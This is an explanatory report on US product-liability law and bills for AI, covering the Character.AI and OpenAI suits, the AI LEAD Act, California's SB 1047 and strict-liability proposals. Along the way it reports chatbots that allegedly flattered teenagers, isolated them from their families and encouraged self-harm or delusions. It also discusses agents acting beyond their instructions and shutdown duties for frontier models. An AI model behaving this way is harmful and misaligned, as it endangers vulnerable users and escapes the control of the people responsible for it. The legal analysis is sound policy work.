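# US Bills on Product Liability for AI Systems

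## What product liability is and why AI fits it awkwardly

Product liability is the branch of United States law that requires makers and sellers of defective products to pay for the harm those products cause. It is mostly state law. Judges developed it case by case over the twentieth century, legislatures added statutes, and the details vary from state to state. Since 2024, members of Congress and state legislators have introduced bills that would settle how far this law, or some substitute for it, applies to AI systems. The bills disagree about whether the developer (the company or person that builds, trains or substantially changes a system), the deployer (the company or person that uses it or offers it to others), or sometimes neither should pay when the system causes harm. If neither pays, the injured person bears the loss. Families have already sued AI companies over deaths under the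 existing rules, so any new statute would add to law that judges are making now.

### An ordinary defective product

If an electric space heater sets fire to a living room, the owner's lawyer will look for one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a loose wire in this heater when the thousands of others from the same line are fine. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every copy shares it. For example, the model may lack a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. A failure to warn is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, as when the manual never says to keep the heater away from curtains.

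The lawyer must also choose a cause of action, the legal ground for suing, and often pleads several. Negligence requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping inspections. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so the loose wire is enough even if the factory inspected its heaters as well as any factory could. The usual justification is that the company can find faults more easily than the buyer and spread the cost of accidents over the price of every heater. Either way, the owner must still prove that the defect caused the fire.

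Strict liability is less strict for design defects than its name suggests. A court can identify a loose wire by comparing the heater with its blueprint, but it needs another standard to judge the blueprint itself. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. An ordinary user expects a heater to get hot, but not to burn the house down if a dog knocks it over. The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In many states the claimant must then show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. For the heater, that would be a tip-over switch, which costs little and which rival heaters have. Deciding whether a safer design was reasonable is close to deciding whether the designer acted reasonably, which makes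 strict liability for design defects similar to negligence.

California, where the largest group of suits against OpenAI is pending, is friendlier to claimants than most states. A claimant there can use either test, although the state's courts reserve the expectation test for products that people can judge from everyday experience, and it is unclear whether a chatbot is one. Under the risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to justify the design.

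### Where AI does not fit

The first difficulty is whether an AI system is a product at all. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, says services are not products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that, according to the Restatement's own notes, numerous commentators wanted software to count as a product. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court agreed, strict liability would probably not apply, but a negligence claim would still be possible because it does not require a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in saying that the court's agreement would be decisive.

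Product liability is also hard to apply to software that produces words, because courts generally refuse to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court suggested that software that fails to work as designed might count as a product. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice resembles both the encyclopedia and the malfunctioning software.

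The way developers make these systems also fits product liability awkwardly. The heater's engineer can point to the place on the drawing where the switch should be, but nobody writes the line that produces a given reply from a language model. Its behavior comes out of training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts and answers well. Developers may therefore argue, as National Law Review notes, that a claimant can identify neither the defect nor the feasible alternative. That argument is weakened by the claimant's ability to attack the choices developers make around the model. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a 16-year-old's suicide, the family argues that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died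 by Suicide* (2025). This is a familiar reasonable alternative design argument, but it works less well for harms nobody expected. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the Senate on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI, warned that courts may treat harm from unexpected capabilities as unforeseeable and decline to impose liability.

Models also change after release. Product law normally judges a product as it was when it left the maker's hands, but a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later, as UIC Law Library points out. The ability to change a chatbot after release can also count against the company. A heater maker cannot remotely add a missing switch to a heater it has sold, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can alter it at any time.

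Finally, one company may train a model, another build an app on it, and a hospital or a bank offer the app to the public. Arnold expected injured people to sue the companies nearest to the harm first, even though these are often smaller and less able to prevent it, while large developers use contracts to shift the cost onto them. Arnold proposed joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Industry has resisted making model developers solely liable. In comments collected for *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, Anthropic warned that doing so could hinder progress, and Salesforce argued that the customer who deploys a general tool is the one who knows the risk. NTIA left the question to courts and legislatures.

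### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent test came from Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. One of Character.AI's defenses was that strict product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

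On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. A judge rules on a motion to dismiss before either side has gathered evidence, assuming that the facts in the complaint are true and asking only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death.

On those assumptions, Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. The order pointed to missing features such as age checks and reporting tools. The negligence and failure-to-warn claims also went forward, but a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress did not. Google stayed in the case as a possible maker of a component part because the plaintiff alleged that it had helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. *Addiction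 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, infers from the order that anyone who supplies a model for someone else's app might be strictly liable for what the app does, a worrying prospect for developers.

Judge Conway left the free-speech question open. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the companies could invoke their users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech organization, calls the court's analysis cursory.

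A post on Eric Goldman's blog also criticizes the product ruling, arguing that nobody can discuss defects in an app without discussing what the app expresses, and that the government cannot constitutionally force most sites to check ages. The first objection is strong against a claim that the chatbot encouraged a suicide, because the encouragement consisted of words, but much weaker against a claim about a missing reporting button. On the second, about five weeks after the order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. A general chatbot is a different case, but the decision means that mandatory age checks are not always unconstitutional.

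None of this reached a higher court. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. That leaves one trial judge's preliminary order, which other courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

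### The suits against OpenAI

The same question has since come up in San Francisco, where the Raine family sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Seven more suits followed in California that November, four of them over suicides. The seven suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 a court order brought twelve cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one court can handle their shared issues before trial. The motion for the order discussed eight of them, five with wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

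By late July the group had grown to about two dozen suits, and lawyers for the families told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Four more followed on October 14. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same day, joining Florida, which had sued in June. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A state can pursue that charge without settling whether ChatGPT is a product. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

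In other cases, a ChatGPT user killed or injured someone else. Causation is then harder to prove, because a court may decide that the user's crime breaks the causal chain between the company and the harm. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, alleges that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of the son who killed her, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI asked a federal judge to halt a separate suit over the same events in favor of the state proceedings. The judge refused, according to the Daily Journal, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and what it knew about self-harm may differ from what it knew about harm to others.

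Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective product, ChatGPT (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account but failed to tell the authorities. Later suits also allege that public-relations officials overrode a safety team that wanted to report the account. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

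### Two federal complications

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from lawsuits that would treat them as the publisher of someone else's words. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection covers only "information provided by another information content provider", and the statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating the material as a content provider. Whether it covers a chatbot's answer therefore depends on who created the answer. A company can argue that its model recombines text that other people wrote, at a user's request. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that writing an AI summary involves rewriting sources and exercising editorial discretion, much as writing a newspaper article does. Arnold also thought that the most sensible reading makes generative AI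 a content creator, but still asked Congress to say so because the ambiguity might otherwise persist. The statute's wording supports their view, at least when the model composes something new. The answer is less clear when a chatbot repeats a web page word for word. Claimants also try to avoid the issue by suing over design features, as they did in the social media cases.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more, while a federal ceiling forbids them to. If Congress set a floor for heater safety, a state could still hold the maker liable for leaving out the tip-over switch. Under a ceiling, a heater that met the federal standard would be safe from that claim. Preemption is express when the statute names the state laws it displaces. Even without such language, a court can find conflict preemption when a company cannot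 obey both laws or when the state rule obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Arnold advised Congress to put a savings clause, a statement that state remedies survive, into any federal AI law. Such a clause helps but does not guarantee that state claims will survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out a suit over a missing airbag even though the federal statute had a savings clause, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. A federal AI law could end some lawsuits in the same way without mentioning them.

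Legislators have taken three positions on AI liability. Some would treat AI as a product and let injured people sue its developer in federal court, as the AI LEAD Act of 2025 proposes. Others would hold developers of frontier models responsible for catastrophic harm. Frontier models are the most capable ones, and bills usually define them by the computing power or money spent on training. The best-known attempt is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A third group wants fewer lawsuits, either through liability shields, which bar or limit suits against protected parties, or by overriding state law.

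## Treating AI as a product: the AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on September 29, 2025. The bill would classify every AI system as a product, settling nationwide a question that Judge Conway answered provisionally in *Garcia*. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer in federal court.

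### The case for the bill

Hawley argues that parents should be able to sue the maker of a chatbot that harms their child, just as they can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified about how chatbots had harmed their children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that companies rush products to market because other people bear the consequences when something goes wrong. The sponsors would let companies choose their own safety measures but hold them liable for the results.

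Most of the endorsers are child-safety and online-harm groups, but they also include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and two organizations that have sued chatbot companies on behalf of families, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. These three have a professional interest in new claims and in the attorney fees that the bill would let courts award, but they also know where such suits fail now. Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that Congress was wrong to shield social media companies under Section 230 and should not repeat the mistake. The only AI developer on the list, the image-generation company Bria, praised the bill for setting clear standards for responsible development, although the sponsors stress in their summary that it prescribes no development steps.

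### What counts as AI, design and harm

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) defines AI systems and their developers very broadly. An AI system is any software that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using machine learning, statistical models or "other algorithmic or computational methods". All software uses computational methods, so a spreadsheet that forecasts sales probably qualifies. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, even for personal use.

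The definition of "design" accounts for the fact that nobody writes the specific code behind a given reply. It covers the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), along with "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A claimant could challenge a decision to train on certain forum posts, or the company's failure to run a test. The drafting isn't quite coherent, though, because the same definition starts from a product's "intended or known" characteristics, and an unexpected skill is not intended and is not known until somebody notices it.

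Harm includes death, injury and property damage, as in other product cases, but also financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Courts usually refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases, so including them expands liability. A job applicant could bring a product claim if a chatbot invented a criminal record for them. Lanphear (2025), a lawyer at Reed Smith, which defends companies in product cases, asks what behavioral distortion is and how anyone would show it, questions the bill leaves to the courts.

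### A chatbot case, ground by ground

Suppose a 15-year-old girl spends months talking to a character on a companion app. She mentions thoughts of hurting herself. The character replies that it alone understands her and that her parents never will, and she ends up in the hospital. The company that runs the app also trained the model. These facts resemble the allegations in *Raine*. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *A.I. LEAD Act*, ChatGPT belittled the boy's bond with his brother in that case.

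Section 101 gives the family four grounds for suing. On each, the family must show that its version is more likely true than not, and that the company's failure or the product's defect was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning one closely enough connected to the harm for the law to count it. The company will probably fight hardest over causation, pointing to the girl's earlier depression or trouble at school.

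For a **negligent design** claim, the family must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. An obvious alternative is a filter that stops the role-play and offers a crisis line when a user mentions self-harm. The company can respond that such filters also interrupt harmless conversations, or that no better design was feasible when it released the app.

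The family doesn't have to show an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this term. The Restatement (Third) uses the same phrase for products so dangerous and of so little value that nobody should sell them, and gives an exploding cigar as an example. A sexual role-play character marketed to 13-year-olds might qualify, but a general companion app probably wouldn't.

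A court may also infer a defect that nobody has identified, if the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not come solely from other causes. This rule works well for a heater that bursts into flames on its own. It would be of little help to this family, because self-harm has many causes. Lanphear objects more generally that what a large model "ordinarily" does depends on its training, its guardrails, where it runs and what the user typed. The objection is weaker when an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, because a jury could reasonably suspect a defect without seeing the code.

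Breaking an applicable safety rule proves a defect, at least for the risks that the rule addresses, while obeying the rule is only evidence of safety. Since January 2026, for example, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software. If the app skipped the reminders, the family would not have to argue that this made it defective, but would still have to connect the missing reminders to the injury. A jury could find the app defective even if it gave every reminder. Lanphear calls the bill's rule "biased" and notes that the European Union's new product liability directive only presumes a defect when a company breaks a safety rule. The bill's asymmetry follows the Restatement (Third) almost word for word, and exists because legislators usually write safety rules as minimums.

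To prove **failure to warn**, the family must show that the company knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and that a reasonable warning would have reduced it. Internal reports about teenagers growing dependent on characters would help the family. The company can reply that every chat carried a notice that the character was not real, and that a stronger notice would have changed nothing. A developer normally doesn't have to warn of an open and obvious risk, but the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to anyone under 18. A company could rebut that presumption, so National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) overstates the rule when it calls the defense "unavailable" against minors.

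**Broken promise.** If the company advertised the app as safe for teenagers and it was not, the family can sue for breach of an express warranty without proving the company was careless. The company will argue that the claim was just sales talk. The bill does not expressly require that anyone relied on the promise, but causation will be hard to prove if neither the girl nor her parents saw it.

Under **strict liability**, the family must show that the app was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Lying about one's age to get an account is foreseeable misuse. Taking "all possible care" is not a defense, but the company can still deny that the app was defective or show that someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause.

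The company's terms of service would offer it little protection. Section 201 voids terms that waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. This wording appears to ban compulsory arbitration, but it may not be enough, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it sets aside the Federal Arbitration Act, and the bill never mentions arbitration. The family would have four years to sue from the time it discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For the girl's own claim, that period would not start until she turned 18. State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue, but only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties.

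Businesses may be unable to sue under the AI LEAD Act. The heading of section 101 refers to "harm to business or consumer", but section 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers.

### When the deployer pays

The U.S. Senate bill tries to stop large developers from shifting costs onto smaller deployers, which Arnold expected them to do. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the system, or when it substantially modifies the system. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated and that alters what the system is for or how it works. A school that licenses a tutoring bot and uses it for tutoring would not be liable, but one that rebuilt the bot as a counselor for suicidal pupils might be. Otherwise, a court must dismiss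 the deployer on request if the developer is in the case and able to pay.

Under an exception in Section 302, a deployer may have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and then try to recover the money. This protects victims and gives deployers a reason to buy from solvent suppliers, but it also means that a hospital bears the risk that a startup whose model it uses can't pay for the harm it causes. The bill's wording is contradictory where both parties are at fault. It makes each "jointly and severally liable", which ordinarily means liable for the whole harm, but only for "the portion of harm" it caused, so a court would have to decide which phrase to follow.

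### Problems in the drafting

The bill's worst gap is that it sets no test of defect for strict liability, the ground in section 101(a)(4). It applies the alternative-design test to the negligence ground in section 101(a)(1). A family suing for negligence must therefore prove carelessness and also show a safer design, while a family suing in strict liability need not prove carelessness and may not have to show a safer design, so any competent lawyer would lead with strict liability.

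Congress could fix this with one sentence, or courts could resolve it in either of two ways. The phrase "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" comes from the Restatement (Second) of 1965, which used the consumer-expectation test, so a court might ask whether parents would expect a companion app to discourage a child from seeking help. Alternatively, a court might conclude that the drafters cited the wrong paragraph, because the alternative-design rule itself refers to "unreasonably dangerous" products, which is the language of (a)(4). The family would then need an engineer to testify about filters. The confusion may result from the bill's mixed sources. Leake & Andersson traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative, business-backed group that drafts bills for state legislators.

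Another problem is that the design and strict-liability rules assess a product "at the time of sale or distribution", which works for a heater but is harder to apply to a model that keeps changing. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. Someone harmed that week could sue over the version they used if each update counts as a new distribution, but might have no claim if distribution happened only once, at launch. The bill also creates no duty to repair a model after release.

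The bill has no size threshold and no exemption for open-source software. Strict product liability normally applies only to those in the business of selling, but under the bill a student who posts a small model online for free would be a developer. Companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, might remain liable for what altered versions do. They know that some users will remove the safeguards, and the bill does not treat a change they could reasonably anticipate as a substantial modification.

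The text also never mentions Section 230. Labeling AI a product does not seem to rule out a Section 230 defense, though National Law Review reads it that way, because the defense does not depend on whether the service is also a product. Hawley knew how to address the issue, since he had introduced a separate bill in 2023 to deny the protection to generative AI.

### Objections and replies

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools and that the United States would fall behind in the AI race. Several Republican senators made a similar point about China at a September 2026 hearing on rogue AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The sponsors reply that innovation and safety are compatible, and Encode AI adds that the same standards already apply to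 cars, toys and drugs. The bill would also cover foreign developers, who would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. Neither side estimates the costs or the injuries avoided. Developers already face negligence suits under state law, so the added burden may be smaller than Reason suggests. Critics cited by National Law Review make a more damaging complaint, that the standards are too vague to guide anyone. Liability is a poor incentive to build safer products if companies can't tell what a court will call defective.

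Free speech is a harder problem for the sponsors. Reason notes that the law on First Amendment protection for AI companies is unsettled, and a chatbot usually causes distress through words. The bill includes a finding that it works "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question with a finding. If other courts follow Judge Conway in separating an app's features from its ideas, the family's claims over a missing crisis filter have a good chance, but a claim that the character's declarations of love distorted the girl's behavior is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment defense.

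Lanphear also objects to the finding that chatbots have already caused deaths, because no court had held a company liable when the bill appeared. This is a fair criticism of the wording but a weak reason to delay, since legislatures regularly act before a verdict.

The most contested clause may be the last, which applies the bill to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. National Law Review raises due process and fairness concerns. The Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that Congress can reach past conduct if it makes that intention clear, as this clause clearly does. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a divided Court refused to let Congress charge a company for retired miners' health care decades after it had left the coal business. An AI company sued over a recent death would have a weaker objection, because it could already expect claims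 under state law. Its objection would be stronger if the bill revived a claim after the state deadline had passed, or imposed strict liability where state law had required negligence.

Lanphear considers a general federal product liability law unprecedented and notes that a filibuster killed an attempt in the 1980s. The AI LEAD Act is narrower because it covers only AI and overrides state law only where the two conflict, leaving states free to adopt stronger protections.

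### Copies and revisions

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included provisions much like those of the AI LEAD Act in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that she released on March 18, 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the same mix of negligence, warranty and strict liability, the same "manifestly unreasonable" exception, and the same treatment of deployers and waivers. Blackburn's draft goes further by repealing Section 230 two years after enactment. It also preserves "generally applicable law", including common law, so ordinary state lawsuits would probably survive despite the stated aim of a single federal rulebook.

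The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, took the idea to the states in July 2026. Its model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, fills several of the gaps in S. 2937:

| Issue | AI LEAD Act | Institute's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Almost any software that assists decisions | General-purpose models capable of serious harm without human control |
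| Test of defect | Alternative design for negligence; none stated for strict liability | Existing state tests, plus human control, safety protocols and testing |
| Changes by others | Developer escapes strict liability if an unanticipated change was the sole cause | Developer must prove that an unforeseeable change caused the harm |
| Past harm | Covered | Not covered, though older models are |

The model bill would also bar the defense that an AI model acted autonomously, and would require developers to keep safety records for six years. If the records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. This would help claimants, who rarely know what a company tested.

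*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, states that only the few companies that train or control frontier models would be liable. But section 6 of the bill also covers distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm. The summary also refers to models trained with 10^26 operations, a measure of computing work, but under the bill a company can qualify as a developer by controlling a sufficiently capable model, however little computing went into it. The bill also treats a model's outputs as products, which invites the First Amendment challenge that Judge Conway avoided by focusing on features.

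New Jersey has a narrower proposal, Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026. It would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill follows a model bill from three advocacy groups, including Fairplay, which had endorsed the AI LEAD Act. A5607 was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

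### Where the bill stands

S. 2937 has seen no action since it was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day of its introduction, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act*. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced," with no House companion. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a separate liability draft in October, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. White House support for the Senate bill is doubtful, since a December 2025 executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

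The bill will die on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first. Durbin, who did not seek re-election, leaves the Senate at the same time. Hawley remains in the Senate. At the September hearing he again called AI systems "a product", this time in support of a planned bill on agents that hack hospitals and banks.

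## Making developers answer for catastrophes and autonomous agents

California's SB 1047 was much narrower than the AI LEAD Act. It covered only the most expensive AI models and required their developers to guard against disasters. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

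### What SB 1047 required

The final bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup that spent $1 million adapting a large model would have had no duties under the bill, and the original developer would have stayed responsible for the adapted version.

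The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause covered other harms of comparable severity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, so repeating publicly available information did not count.

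Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. Before release, it had to run the tests and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and from 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The underlying standard was reasonable care, so a developer that took sensible precautions and suffered a disaster anyway would not have broken the law.

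Only the state could enforce these duties, and victims got no new right to sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

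Wiener had accepted large changes in August, many of them in response to Anthropic. Under the amended bill, developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and executives no longer risked perjury charges over their safety statements. The amendments also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

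After those changes, some supporters argued that the bill added little to existing law, because Californians already have a general duty to take reasonable care. The standard was mostly the same, but negligence law normally applies after someone is hurt, and SB 1047 would have let the state sue earlier. It would also have made safety protocols public, so a victim's lawyer could compare what a company promised with what it did. A victim could probably also have cited a breach of the bill as evidence of negligence.

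### The fight over the veto

Wiener's best argument was that the leading companies had already promised to test their models for these dangers, and the bill would hold them to it. In July, Anthropic had asked for fewer rules set in advance and more responsibility for outcomes. In August, it wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that state rules would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted, and that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving because it applied to any company doing business in the state.

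Investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, objected that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose tool. Critics in the open-source community feared that developers would stop publishing their models if they had to be able to shut them down. The final text largely addressed this concern by applying the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled. Developers still risked liability for what others did with the remaining copies.

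In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict rules on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. His first objection is fair, but a bill that covered small models would have burdened the startups its opponents were worried about. His second is weaker, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous in any setting.

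California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Each lets the state seek penalties for violations, but neither makes a developer liable to victims for the harm its model causes.

### The case for strict liability

SB 1047 would still have required victims to prove carelessness. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands or logging in to websites, and carelessness is difficult to prove when one does something nobody asked for. Law professor Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case for dropping the requirement. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changing the law so that AI companies answer for both the conduct of their systems and catastrophic risks.

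In a negligence case, a court usually looks for a particular precaution the company should have taken, and rarely considers whether the company should have trained or released the model at all. If every developer runs the same tests and those tests miss a harmful behavior, the victim may be unable to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Hawthorne likewise suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be inadequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties.

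Product liability does not solve this, because a claimant who has to show a reasonable alternative design will struggle if nobody yet knows how to build an agent that reliably stays within its instructions. Perversely, the safety problems furthest from a solution therefore produce the weakest claims.

American law already has a rule for activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbor's broken windows even if it did everything right, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay if it bites someone. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the same rule should cover frontier AI development. Porcaro (2026) agrees in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* and sees the rule as a framework that is ready to use. The rule is appealing because it gives companies a reason to look for dangers nobody else has thought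 of and to delay releases they cannot make safe.

Courts may not agree. They generally ask whether an activity is uncommon and whether it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but using one is not. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical that leaked from a rail car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Much therefore depends on whether developers can reliably contain their agents, or whether agents remain dangerous despite reasonable care, as dynamite does. If developers can contain them, negligence law is enough. A legislature could settle the question by statute.

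California has already removed one defense without going that far. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, and the claimant must prove the rest of the case.

### Two state bills

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures that would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. It would apply to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophe. Such a company would be liable without proof of fault or defect if its model caused:

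- at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, from one event or over 12 months;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months; or
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum cost.

Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole harm and could recover a share from the others. The act would exempt deployers, users, cloud providers and universities, though other laws would still apply to them. Contracts that shift the cost onto them would be void. Victims and the state attorney general could sue.

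Thresholds keep small disputes out but produce arbitrary results. Families would have a claim under the act if a model killed 100 people, but would have to rely on negligence or product liability if it killed 99. The bill also allows civil penalties of up to $5 million "per violation," but it is unclear what a developer would have to do to violate it, because the bill declares an activity dangerous and makes developers pay for the consequences without forbidding anything.

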